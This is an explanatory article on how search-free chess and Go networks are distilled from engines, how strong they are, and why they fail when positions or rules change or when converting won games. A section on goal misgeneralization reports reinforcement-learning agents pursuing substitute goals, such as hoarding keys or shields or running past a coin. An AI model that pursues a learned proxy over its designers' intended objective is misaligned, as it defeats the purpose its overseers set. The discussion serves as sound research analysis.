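# Search-free chess and Go policies when positions, rules or objectives change

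## How an engine's search becomes a search-free policy

Strong chess and Go engines choose their moves by search, which means examining possible continuations and comparing where they lead. A search-free policy is a neural network that picks a move from the current position without examining continuations. Researchers usually build one by training a network to reproduce the moves or evaluations of an engine that does search. In ordinary chess, the resulting network can compete with very strong humans in fast online games. But if something that was fixed during training changes, such as the starting position, the rules, the scoring or the strength of the opponent, the network may keep choosing moves that were right for reasons that no longer apply.

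In chess a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot escape, and many games end in draws. Castling moves the king and a rook in a single turn, and en passant is a pawn capture available for one turn only. Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth about one pawn. In Go the players take turns placing stones on a grid, normally 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives a number of points, the komi, to make up for Black moving first. A weaker Go player may also start with handicap stones on the board. The chess counterpart is piece odds, where the stronger side starts without one or more pieces.

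### Search, policy and value

Stockfish, generally regarded as the strongest chess engine, uses alpha-beta search. It tries a move, then the replies, then the answers to those replies, and scores the positions at the end of each line with an evaluation function. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option at every turn. Alpha-beta pruning saves time by abandoning a line once the search finds that one of the players would have avoided it. In recent versions, the evaluation function is a small neural network built for speed.

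AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, works differently. Its network has a policy part, which outputs a probability for each move, and a value part, which outputs the expected result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a plain account of it. Starting from the current position *s*, the search repeatedly walks down a tree of moves, at each step taking the move *a* with the highest total of

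Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N counts visits, Q is the average value the search has found so far in positions after the move, and c is a constant (1.5 in Braun's system). When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update Q for each move on the path to it. A move with a high probability therefore gets visits early, but it keeps getting them only if the positions that follow evaluate well. In Braun's example, the network first gives a high probability to a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, Q drops, and the visits shift to a safer move.

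The first evaluation in this process already contains a complete set of move probabilities, so the network can play without search by choosing the most probable move. A network used this way is called the raw network. It can also play using only its value part, by evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the best. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe this as emulating a search of depth one, which takes roughly 20 evaluations per move. Such a player is usually called search-free, though the term is a little generous.

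The playing strength that search adds is usually measured in Elo. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 76% for a 200-point lead. Human ratings run from around 500 for weak players to 3000 for the best, though the numbers depend on the pool of players. Braun tested a small network of 6.3 million parameters against Stockfish 13, using the same weights with different amounts of search. The network rated 1,658 with the policy alone, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, and 3,251 with 100,000.

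### Distilling Stockfish

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. The reference case in chess is ChessBench, a dataset that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They extracted the positions from 10 million games played on the chess site Lichess in February 2023 and removed duplicates. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each position and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move. This produced about 530 million state values, each the expected result of a position, and 15.3 billion action values, each the expected result after a given move. The evaluations would have taken about 8,864 days on a single unparallelised Stockfish.

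Stockfish's centipawn scores became win percentages through a formula that Lichess uses:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn converts to 59%, three pawns to 75%, and any forced mate to 100%. The networks learn to assign each percentage to one of 128 equal bins because large networks tend to train better on this kind of classification than on predicting the raw number (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024, *Stop Regressing*).

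Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on three targets. Each target gives a different way of choosing a move.

| Target | Input | Training label | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | Position s and one legal move a | Stockfish's win percentage after that move | The move with the highest predicted value: argmax over a of Q(s, a) |
| State value | Position s | Stockfish's win percentage for the position | The move leading to the position s′ that is worst for the opponent: argmin over a of V(s′) |
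| Behavioural cloning | Position s | Stockfish's best move | The most probable move: argmax over a of P(a) |

The state-value rule takes a minimum because it is the opponent's turn in s′, so the prediction is from the opponent's side.

These targets preserve different amounts of the engine's analysis. With 9-million-parameter networks and the same million games, the action-value player rated 235 points above the state-value player and 492 above behavioural cloning. Much of that lead came from having more training examples, since a million games yield 1.6 billion action values but only about 55 million positions. When Ruoss and colleagues gave every network 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value players were level, while cloning still trailed by about 250 points. They attribute cloning's deficit to the best-move label, which discards everything else the engine computed and is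 the same whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost at once. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

A separate program generates the legal moves, and the policy chooses only among those. Ruoss and colleagues tested the networks without that filter on 1,000 random boards from each of three sources. The cloned network's top choice was legal at least 99.5% of the time. The action-value network's top choice was legal on none of the boards from standard openings and on 10.5% of the puzzle boards, because its training data contained no scores for illegal moves. So the cloned network has learned which moves standard chess allows, while the stronger action-value network relies on the separate program to exclude illegal moves.

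Memorising positions cannot explain how well the networks play. Only 1.33% of the starting boards in the puzzle test appear in the training data, yet the largest network, with 270 million parameters, got every move of the solution right in 95.4% of the puzzles.

### Training on one's own search

Self-play reaches a search-free policy without an outside engine. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random play, with no knowledge of the games except their rules. The program plays against itself, using search for every move, and stores each position together with the share of visits that each move received and the final result. Training then pulls the policy toward the visit shares and the value toward the result. In Braun's version the quantity to minimise, leaving out some auxiliary terms, is

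− Σ π(a) log p(a) − Σ z(k) log v(k)

where π(a) is the search's visit share for move a, p(a) is the policy network's probability, z marks the actual result among win, draw and loss, and v gives the predicted probabilities of those results. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

This is also distillation, with the network's own search as the teacher. The policy learns to give in one pass an answer that took the search several hundred evaluations (300 to 800 visits per move in Braun's run). Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. KataGo applies the same principle to Go, and Braun credits it with showing how far changes to search, training and architecture can reduce the computation needed. The same training method works for different games, but a network trained for one game does not transfer to another. *Learning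 to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that an AlphaZero network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

Recent Leela networks combine elements of self-play and the ChessBench approach. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) avoided the heavy computation of generating new games by training on a fixed set from Leela's April 2024 run, in which a network of about 100 million parameters had searched 600 nodes per move. The new network was stronger than the one whose searches it was trained on.

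Training a network to imitate search creates a mismatch when the network then plays without search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) identify two sources of this mismatch. First, search visit counts are only a noisy guide to the move that wins most often for a player who will not search on later turns either. Second, the training positions come from games between players that search, while the raw network reaches different positions when it plays on its own. To correct for both, they fine-tuned a strong Leela network through self-play without search for 2,000 training steps. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, and they warn that even this figure is inflated because it comes from choosing the best of many configurations. The experiment does not show whether the mismatch matters little in normal chess or a short round of fine-tuning cannot repair it.

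### How strong the raw networks are

Ruoss and colleagues compared their networks with AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish in 2024. The "simulations" in the table are visits in the tree search.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Lichess Elo against humans | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M parameters | 2025 | 2054 | – | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136M | 2259 | 2156 | – | 94.5% |
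| Transformer, 270M | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | – | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | – | – | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | – | – | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 2224 | – | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 2318 | – | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 2620 | – | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | – | 99.8% |

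Searching with 400 simulations raises the rating of Leela's policy network by 566 Elo points and that of AlphaZero's by 693. The largest transformer is rated 412 points below the Stockfish setting that supplied its labels. It is about as strong as Leela's policy network, but it needs one evaluation for each legal move, while Leela's network needs only one evaluation to choose a move.

The columns use different rating scales. The tournament ratings come from 400 games between each pair of players, and Ruoss and colleagues anchored them by setting the 270M transformer to its Lichess rating against bots, which is why 2299 appears twice. The 2895 comes from 174 games that the same transformer played only against humans. On a single scale, the 596-point difference would predict a 97% score for the higher-rated player, which makes no sense for two ratings of the same network. Ruoss and colleagues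 suggest three possible reasons for the difference. Humans resign lost games that bots play out. The two pools of players rarely meet, so their ratings may have drifted apart. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably.

The more recent *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a chess transformer that follows style instructions in plain English, rates the same three networks directly against Stockfish. It gives 2403 for the 9M version, 2584 for the 136M and 2505 for the 270M. This puts the smallest network about 100 points below the largest, instead of 274, and the middle one above both. Older papers can also differ on the same player. Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's policy network at 1620, a figure they took from the work of Ruoss and colleagues as it stood at the time. A search-free player's Elo rating is hard to interpret without knowing its opponents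 and the anchor used to set the scale.

By 2026 the strongest published raw networks came from Leela. Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament with the 270M transformer's rating again fixed at 2299. Their 191-million-parameter network, Leela-CF, scored 2374 (±37) with its policy alone and 2466 (±36) when it evaluated the position after each legal move. The policy-only version needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, against 427 billion for the 270M transformer. Much of the improvement comes from an architecture that treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and adapts to how pieces move across the board.

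Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested BT4, a public Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues believe is the one rated 2374. Its policy alone beat a human rated over 2100 five games to none. It also solved 93.2% of a large set of checkmate puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% on mates in one move to 70.7% on mates in five, as one would expect without search. Miłosz and colleagues measured 58.0% on a set of mates in exactly five moves.

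Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. The evidence from play against humans consists of online blitz games and that one five-game match, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls used to award titles. The researchers also give a reason to distrust puzzle scores as a measure of strength. When they trained BT4 on puzzles alone, its accuracy on their main puzzle set rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points.

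Full engines remain far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, from a separate list with its own pool of opponents.

### What the input and the label contain

A search-free policy can respond only to what its input shows, and training can shape it only through the labels. In the chess networks described above, these contain the following:

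- A ChessBench network receives the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights, any en passant square, a counter of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. An action-value network also receives the candidate move.
- A Leela network receives the current board and the seven before it, a mark on any that repeated an earlier position, castling rights and a similar counter.
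- The label is a win percentage or a best move in ChessBench. In self-play it is the search's visit shares together with the result of the game.

They leave out a good deal that the engine's search used or took for granted:

- The line calculated. A label of 75% carries no trace of the continuation behind it or of the threat that made a quiet move necessary. Visit shares cover only the first move. Whether a network rebuilds part of the line internally is a separate question.
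- The game's history. A ChessBench network receives no earlier positions, so it cannot detect a draw by threefold repetition. Leela's seven earlier boards cover only the recent past.
- The rules. No input states how the pieces move or which special moves exist, and every label assumes standard chess. (Some Go networks do receive the komi as an input.)
- The winning condition. The labels take for granted that checkmate wins and that a draw is worth half a win. A single percentage also cannot separate a near-certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing, although Leela's three-way prediction can.
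- The opponent's strength. Stockfish's scores rest on the best replies it could find, and self-play results come from games against an equal. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves, does take both players' ratings as input.

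## When a learned move preference goes out of date

Suppose a network learned to play one game, such as standard chess, and now plays a changed version of it. In the original game, the teacher preferred a move because its search found where the move led. The training labels leave out those continuations, so the network learns only to rate certain moves highly when the pieces are arranged in certain ways. If the change removes the consequences that made a move good but leaves most of the arrangement in place, the network can still rate the move highly.

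Write Q_M(s, a) for the action value of a move under M, and q(s, a) for the network's estimate of it. The policy picks π(s) = argmax over a of q(s, a), and its loss in the changed game is

loss(s) = max over a of Q_M′(s, a) − Q_M′(s, π(s))

The loss is zero when no move in M′ is better than the chosen one. Otherwise, it measures how much of the expected result was lost by choosing that move. For a policy network or a cloned network, the move probability replaces q, and the loss formula stays the same.

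Losses in M′ can arise in two ways. If M′ has different rules or a different way of winning, the same position has two correct values, one for each game. A network whose input does not include the rules would make mistakes in M′ even if it had learned Q_M perfectly. If M′ keeps the rules of chess and only starts from an unusual position, such as one with a bishop missing, each position still has one correct value, and a perfect copy of Q_M would still choose the best move. Any loss then comes from q differing from Q_M on positions that training did not cover.

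Measuring a move's value under the training conditions requires a training counterpart. If only the rules changed, the counterpart is the same position scored under M. If a piece is missing, it is the position with the piece put back. A move is outdated if it was best in the counterpart but is worse than some other legal move in M′. A move that was inferior in the counterpart and is still inferior in M′ is an ordinary mistake. If the teacher rated several moves equally, it gave the network no preference to keep, so a loss in M′ is not evidence of an outdated preference.

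### A pawn move for a missing bishop

When White has a bishop on its starting square, f1, advancing the pawn from g2 to g3 lets the bishop go to g2, where it controls a long diagonal and guards f3 and h3, which the pawn no longer protects. If the game starts without that bishop, the advance still weakens those two squares, but there is no bishop to move to g2 and guard them. The win percentages below are invented.

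| Move | True value, bishop on f1 | True value, bishop missing | Network's estimate, bishop missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to g3 | 56% | 26% | 36% |
| Knight to f3 | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Pawn to a4 | 47% | 26% | 28% |

The network's estimates are all well below the values with the bishop on the board, so its output does reflect the missing piece. But it still ranks the moves in the same order and plays g3, which loses 31 − 26 = 5 percentage points. The same choice lost nothing with the bishop on f1, so the preference for g3 is out of date.

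In two variations on the example, the network loses the same 5 points for different reasons. A weaker network might play a4, which costs 5 points without the bishop. This is an ordinary mistake, because a4 would have cost 9 points with the bishop. Or suppose the teacher had rated g3 and the knight move at 56% each. If the network then plays g3, it has not kept any preference, because the labels never ranked g3 above the knight move. Such ties occur in practice, and Ruoss and colleagues broke them arbitrarily when they recorded Stockfish's best move.

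The teacher searched for only a fraction of a second, so a half-point gap between two moves could reverse on a second run. Anyone counting outdated moves should set a minimum gap in advance and treat smaller gaps as ties.

Something like the example seems to happen in real play. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that standard networks playing without their bishops "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence".

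### Telling the cases apart

A fall in Elo combines the effects of these causes. In the table, the best available result drops from 56% to 31% when the bishop disappears, so even a perfect player would score 25 percentage points lower against the same opponent. Only the last 5 points come from the choice of move, and we can't tell from a rating whether an outdated preference, an ordinary mistake or a tie caused them.

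Ratings from different variants come from different pools of opponents, so the difference between them would not measure how much the change weakened a policy. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network by behavioural cloning, tested it on unusual positions and variants, and used Elo only to rank the players within each tournament.

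The same researchers also judged single moves, which is closer to what the definition needs. They counted how often the network's move was among the top one, three, five or ten choices of Stockfish 17, searching to a depth of 20. The network matched the top choice less often where many moves were good, as one would expect from near-ties, so the loss is a better measure than agreement. They evaluated each move only in the position being tested. To separate outdated moves from ordinary mistakes, they would also have to score the same move in the position's training counterpart.

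The referee has to be competent in M′. Stockfish can judge a position with a missing bishop, but not a game with a different way of winning. In endgames with very few pieces, the referee can be exact, because tablebases store the result of perfect play from every position. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases to check Leela's choices in three- and four-piece endgames, both with search and with the policy alone. Leela had trained on the same rules, so the errors they found show its ordinary mistakes.

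Where no strong engine exists for M′, a network retrained in M′ can be used to judge moves, but it may have inherited the preference it is supposed to judge. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then retrained them to reach a different object. After retraining, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. A chess network fine-tuned from a standard one could likewise keep favouring g3. Training the judging network from scratch or giving it search would reduce this risk.

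*EVOKE* (2026), which trains agents to apply what they know about a game to new goals, offers an example of how to count outdated moves once both scores are available. It builds 812 pairs of goals from 134 games that the agents had not seen. The two goals in a pair share the same state, history and available actions, but no action makes progress toward both. An agent solves a pair if its top choice is right under each goal, which random choice achieves 0.3% of the time. A habitual error is a choice that would have been right for the other goal. The initial policy solved 19.5% of the pairs, and more than half of its errors were habitual. In chess, a pair would be one position scored under M and under M′, and an outdated move would be a habitual error.

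The chess count also needs a baseline, because a move that is best in M is often still decent in M′, so a careless player will sometimes choose it. The count is evidence of a persisting preference only if the move that was best in M appears among the errors more often than other moves that are about equally bad in M′.

Another control rules out general weakness. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also tests its agents on levels where the intended goal and a substitute goal call for the same behaviour, to check that low scores elsewhere are not due to a lack of ability. The chess equivalent is a set of positions from M′ where the best move has not changed. A network that plays these well and loses mainly where the best move has changed probably has an outdated preference. If it plays both kinds badly, the new positions are too unfamiliar for it.

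### A means pursued as an end

Researchers disagree about what a run of outdated moves would reveal about the network. On one account, the network treats a means as an end, a problem known more generally as goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term for an agent that still acts capably in a changed environment but scores badly, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward from the one it was trained on. If the agent instead gets stuck or acts at random, they call that a capability failure.

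Their Keys and Chests experiment closely resembles the bishop example. An agent moved through a maze and earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

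Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same pattern in an agent that could collect apples and shields. It earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and each shield protected it from one attack. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, did not do this.

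Under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new setting, the agent is capable of the intended task and its behaviour fits some other goal. The agent need not represent a goal internally. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. g3 would therefore count as goal misgeneralization only if the network could quickly learn to play well without the bishop and its moves fit another aim, such as opening the bishop's diagonal.

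The distinction Beren Millidge draws in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization* explains why a search-free policy might behave this way. A direct optimiser, such as tree search, works out an answer afresh for each situation. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from situations to good answers and then applies it. Reward shapes the mapping during training, but the policy does not consult reward when it acts. A search-free policy is amortised, so it has no step at which it could discover that g3 now leads nowhere.

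Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, turn the confusion of means and ends into a formula. Let r be the true reward of a state and V its value, meaning the reward to be expected from there on. A substitute reward r̂ conflates the two if, up to scaling and a constant shift,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V, with β between 0 (excluded) and 1

In their example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state with reward −1 to reach a large reward, and then spends a long time in a neutral state. A small bonus for the intermediate state makes the best policy under r̂ stay there forever, which is the worst possible result under r.

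This does not carry over directly to chess networks. The only true reward in chess is the result of the game, so every win percentage in ChessBench is already a value. Choosing the move with the highest value is correct play in M, because the policy compares the values of moves and does not add them up as rewards during the game. Problems arise when M′ changes V and the network's estimates do not change to match.

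The strongest evidence for the goal account would be behaviour that is coherent as well as wrong. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. For a sequence of actions τ they compare

p_agent(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ over d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

The agent probability, p_agent, is the probability of a trajectory τ averaged over possible goals R, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand, η(R). The device probability is the same kind of average over fixed policies d that need not serve any goal. The test diagnoses goal misgeneralization when reward is low and p_agent is larger than the device probability. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to its target's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device (lower means more likely), so the test classed it as goal-directed. A policy that got stuck scored 72 as an agent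 and 69 as a device, so the test classed it as a device.

The grid world had one candidate goal per square. Nobody has a comparable list of candidate goals for chess, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a related standard, attributing a goal to a system only to the extent that the goal helps predict its behaviour.

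Brown and Young found that agents can develop coherent preferences that their training did not require. They gave each of 24 objects a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs held out from the fitting, although the agents had trained with only one goal object at a time. This suggests that behaviour outside the training data can have a simple structure, but it doesn't show that the agents have a goal, since a network that merely responds to shape and colour could produce the same ordering.

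### Prediction error with no goal behind it

The rival account is that q is just a regression that extrapolates badly. Many ChessBench positions lack a bishop, but usually after an exchange, with other pieces gone and the pawns moved. A missing bishop with everything else on its starting square is rare, and q can easily give more weight to the familiar pawns than to the empty square. Few people would attribute a goal to an image classifier that makes the same kind of error by recognising huskies from the snow behind them.

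Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that failures of capability and of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, which is how Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks. This difficulty also fits Millidge's account, in which an amortised agent's behaviour in new situations depends entirely on how well its function approximator generalises.

Belrose and Pope defend a general version of this view, which they call goal reductionism, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that a network learns many heuristics that particular contexts trigger, and that talk of goals only summarises the resulting behaviour. Quoting Millidge, they add that keeping a goal separate from the machinery that achieves it is inefficient, because the system must retain information that its present task does not need. Training a chess network for one way of winning does not favour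 that separation. Belrose and Pope are arguing against a claim about scheming AI systems, but this part of their case applies at least as well to a network that does one thing.

Their view leaves open which heuristics will dominate in an unfamiliar position, and a chess player facing such a network would want to know this.

Part of the dispute is over the word "misgeneralisation". Nate Soares argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023) that a system may never have had the intended concept, and so had nothing to misgeneralise. He gives the example of primates that invented contraception, which had not misapplied a concept of reproductive fitness because they were never pursuing it. Several replies defend the term as a description of behaviour from the designer's point of view. In one, a contributor to the definition by Langosco and colleagues admits that it "is flawed in many ways"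 but knows of no better one.

The remedy depends on which account is right. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the environment should reduce failures of capability, but can make matters worse if the system plans toward the wrong goal. Suppose someone adds search to the network that plays g3. The search will use the correct rules and pieces, but it still relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network overrates an open diagonal, more search may just find more efficient ways to open it. If the error affects only this one move, a few hundred nodes of search may correct it.

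More varied training should help under either explanation, so an improvement would not show which one is right. Langosco and colleagues found such an improvement in CoinRun, a game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

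The two accounts predict different errors. If a network treats the bishop's diagonal as a goal in itself, it should follow g3 with moves that keep the diagonal open, even when other moves are better. If g3 is a local prediction error, it should become rarer as the position looks less like an ordinary opening, and later moves should not build on it. The moves alone are enough to test this, although looking inside the network for traces of the missing bishop could also help.

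CoinRun also gives a reason to test the policy and value networks separately. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the policy moved the agent through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far, but the value network rated positions just before the wall highest. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

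## Why search-free players fail to finish won games

Search-free networks can go wrong even when the rules, pieces and scoring are the same as in training. In ordinary chess, a network can reach a won position and then move its pieces back and forth until the game ends in a draw. Ruoss and colleagues saw this happen with their ChessBench transformers. Leela's developers had seen a similar problem, and in 2020 they added an extra output to their networks to reduce it.

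### Many winning moves, one score

The problem starts with the labels, which Ruoss and colleagues made from Stockfish's evaluations. They converted centipawns to win percentages with a curve that is steepest when the game is level and flattens as the advantage grows. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it outputs the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and they recorded every such case as 100%, the top of their 128 bins.

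| Stockfish's evaluation | Win percentage | Bin (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pawn ahead | 59.1% | 76 |
| 3 pawns ahead | 75.1% | 97 |
| 9 pawns ahead (about a queen) | 96.5% | 124 |
| 14 pawns ahead | 99.4% | 128 |
| Mate in 30 | 100% | 128 |
| Mate in 3 | 100% | 128 |

The top bin begins at 127/128, or 99.2%, which corresponds to about 1,316 centipawns under the conversion formula (ln(127) / 0.00368208). Any lead of more than about 13 pawns therefore falls in the same bin as every forced mate. The bins are much finer near a level position, where each covers only 8 or 9 centipawns.

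The training target spreads each label slightly over the neighbouring bins, which leaves a small difference between 99.4% and 100%. But mate in 3 and mate in 30 have the same label, so finer bins would not help distinguish them.

The player chooses the move with the highest average over the predicted bins. In a won position, several moves may score around 99.5%, and small prediction errors then decide their order. Ruoss and colleagues describe the result as playing "somewhat randomly". After the first five moves of a game the player always takes the top-scoring move, so the choice isn't strictly random, but these small differences in score have little to do with how soon each move wins.

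In one game between the 9M transformer and a human with a Lichess blitz rating of 2145, a knight check on h6 would have forced mate in three moves. The network instead played a knight check on d6, which forced mate in five. Both moves belong in the top bin. The slower mate would have done no harm if the network had carried it through, but the network has no record of its previous choice. On the next turn it scores the new position from scratch and may pick a move from a different winning plan.

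Suppose a network has a king and rook against a bare king. One good plan starts by advancing the king, and another starts by moving the rook to a different file. If the network advances the king on one turn and retreats it on the next to prepare something else, every position along the way is still won, but mate is no closer.

A search-free chess player can fail to finish a won game even if it was trained on perfect value labels. Every winning move has a value of 1, so a player that always picks a move worth 1 can stay in won positions indefinitely. To win, it also has to make progress, for example by reducing the distance to mate. Discounting can encourage this by making a win worth less the further off it is. With a hypothetical discount of 1% per move, mate in 3 would be worth 0.97 and mate in 30 would be worth 0.74, so the network would favor the shorter win. Go networks also play loose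 moves when they are far ahead, but each stone helps to fill the board, so the game still ends.

### Repeated positions

In chess, either player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and the game is drawn automatically when it occurs for the fifth. A player can also claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Monroe and colleagues include the information needed for both rules in a complete description of a game's state. ChessBench's input has a counter for the fifty-move rule but no record of earlier positions, so the network can't distinguish a move that produces a position for the second time from one that produces it for the third.

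A player who makes steady progress would hardly need the game's history, so lacking it is not really a separate defect. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that the repetition rules do not change the outcome of chess under perfect play. If one side can force a win without those rules, it also has a winning strategy in which no position occurs twice.

Every won position has a largest fifty-move count, m, at which it is still a win. If a player makes a winning move at count m without capturing or moving a pawn, the next position is still won at count m + 1, so its own largest winning count is at least m + 1. The largest winning count therefore rises with every move of a winning line until someone captures or moves a pawn, so no position can repeat before then. Captures and pawn moves are irreversible, so no earlier position can return after one either.

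In a won position, then, the network's indecision causes the repetitions. An opponent can try to cause them by checking repeatedly, but this works only if the network keeps answering with moves that return to earlier positions. History does become useful after the network has strayed from the direct route to mate, since some positions on that route may already have occurred twice.

Leela supports this reading. Its networks receive information about recent repetitions, and it normally searches as well, but its developers still wanted to reduce what they called "shuffling".

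### Stockfish as the finisher

Ruoss and colleagues made a separate repair for each problem. Before choosing a move, their program checks whether it would trigger a threefold repetition, and if so sets that move's win percentage to 50%. A winning player will then avoid the move and a losing player will seek it, which is correct in both cases. The check looks only one move ahead, and they note that their player still cannot avoid positions where the opponent can force a repetition.

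To fix indecision, the program plays Stockfish's highest-ranked choice among the network's top five moves if both the network and Stockfish score all five above 99%. Stockfish distinguishes short mates from long ones, which the labels do not, and its preference is consistent from one turn to the next. If only three moves win and the fourth and fifth lead to a draw, the rule should not apply, and the network's indecision among the three may remain.

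Critics objected that a player with this arrangement is not entirely search-free. The blog post *Distilling Stockfish into a Transformer* (2024) agrees that the labels already rely on Stockfish's tree search, and adds that in some cases the model needs a hard-coded search to finish its games. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* discusses similar objections from Yoav Goldberg, including the claim that it would be very hard for a network to learn the repetition rule from observation.

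That post nevertheless calls these objections fairly minor. Earlier moves hardly ever affect which move is best now, and a player can be very strong without knowing the repetition rule, especially if its opponents don't exploit the gap. Stockfish takes over only after the network has reached a position where it rates five moves as near-certain wins, so the fallback cannot explain how the network got there.

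The complaint still applies to the ratings, because a rating measures results, and turning a won position into a win is part of the result. Ruoss and colleagues do not report how many games Stockfish finished or what their networks would score without it, so we can't tell how many of the Elo points the networks earned on their own. The puzzles and the tests on single moves are better evidence of what the networks have learned, because they don't require finishing a long game.

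### What unfinished wins can explain

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that unfinished wins, tactical mistakes and differences between the two pools of players may explain why the 270M transformer had a lower Lichess rating against bots (2299) than against humans (2895). Unfinished wins would lower its rating more against bots, because humans resign hopeless positions while bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win.

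Unfinished wins can account for only a small part of the gap. Measured on a single scale, the gap is the difference between scoring about 97% and 50% against opponents rated 2299. A player who draws a won game loses half a point, so to lose 47 percentage points this way, the network would have to turn 94% of all its games from wins into draws, or 47% of them from wins into losses. That is hard to believe, particularly with Stockfish available to finish some of the games. If one game in ten went from a win to a draw, a player scoring around 50% would lose about 35 Elo points.

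The evidence for tactical mistakes is more direct, though anecdotal. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of National Master level and above to study the network's games. The players found that it played aggressively, sacrificing often and choosing moves that were difficult to answer even when they were not objectively best. Human opponents often failed to find the refutation. Most of its losses to bots resulted from a single tactical blunder, such as a bishop capture on h3 that lost a piece to a pawn advance.

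The difference between the pools also matters, because fewer than 4.5% of the games behind the transformers' bot ratings were against humans. The *Skepticism* post notes that Lichess does not pair bots with people through its normal matchmaking, so humans have to seek out bots to challenge, and those who do may be unusual. One of the researchers replied in the comments that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost 2 of 365 games against humans, and that many of its low-rated opponents were strong players using second accounts. The post's author accepted this and withdrew the doubt about the network's strength.

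### Leela's estimate of the moves left

Leela's developers dealt with slow wins by adding a third output, "moves left", beside the policy and value. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced this output, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The network can learn this from its own training games because their lengths are known.

Search alone had not solved the problem. The formula that guides search uses Q, the average result found so far for each move, and a term that contains the policy network's probabilities. When every reasonable move wins, the Q values are almost equal, so the policy term determines most of the visits. The search therefore tends to choose the moves that the policy already rated most probable.

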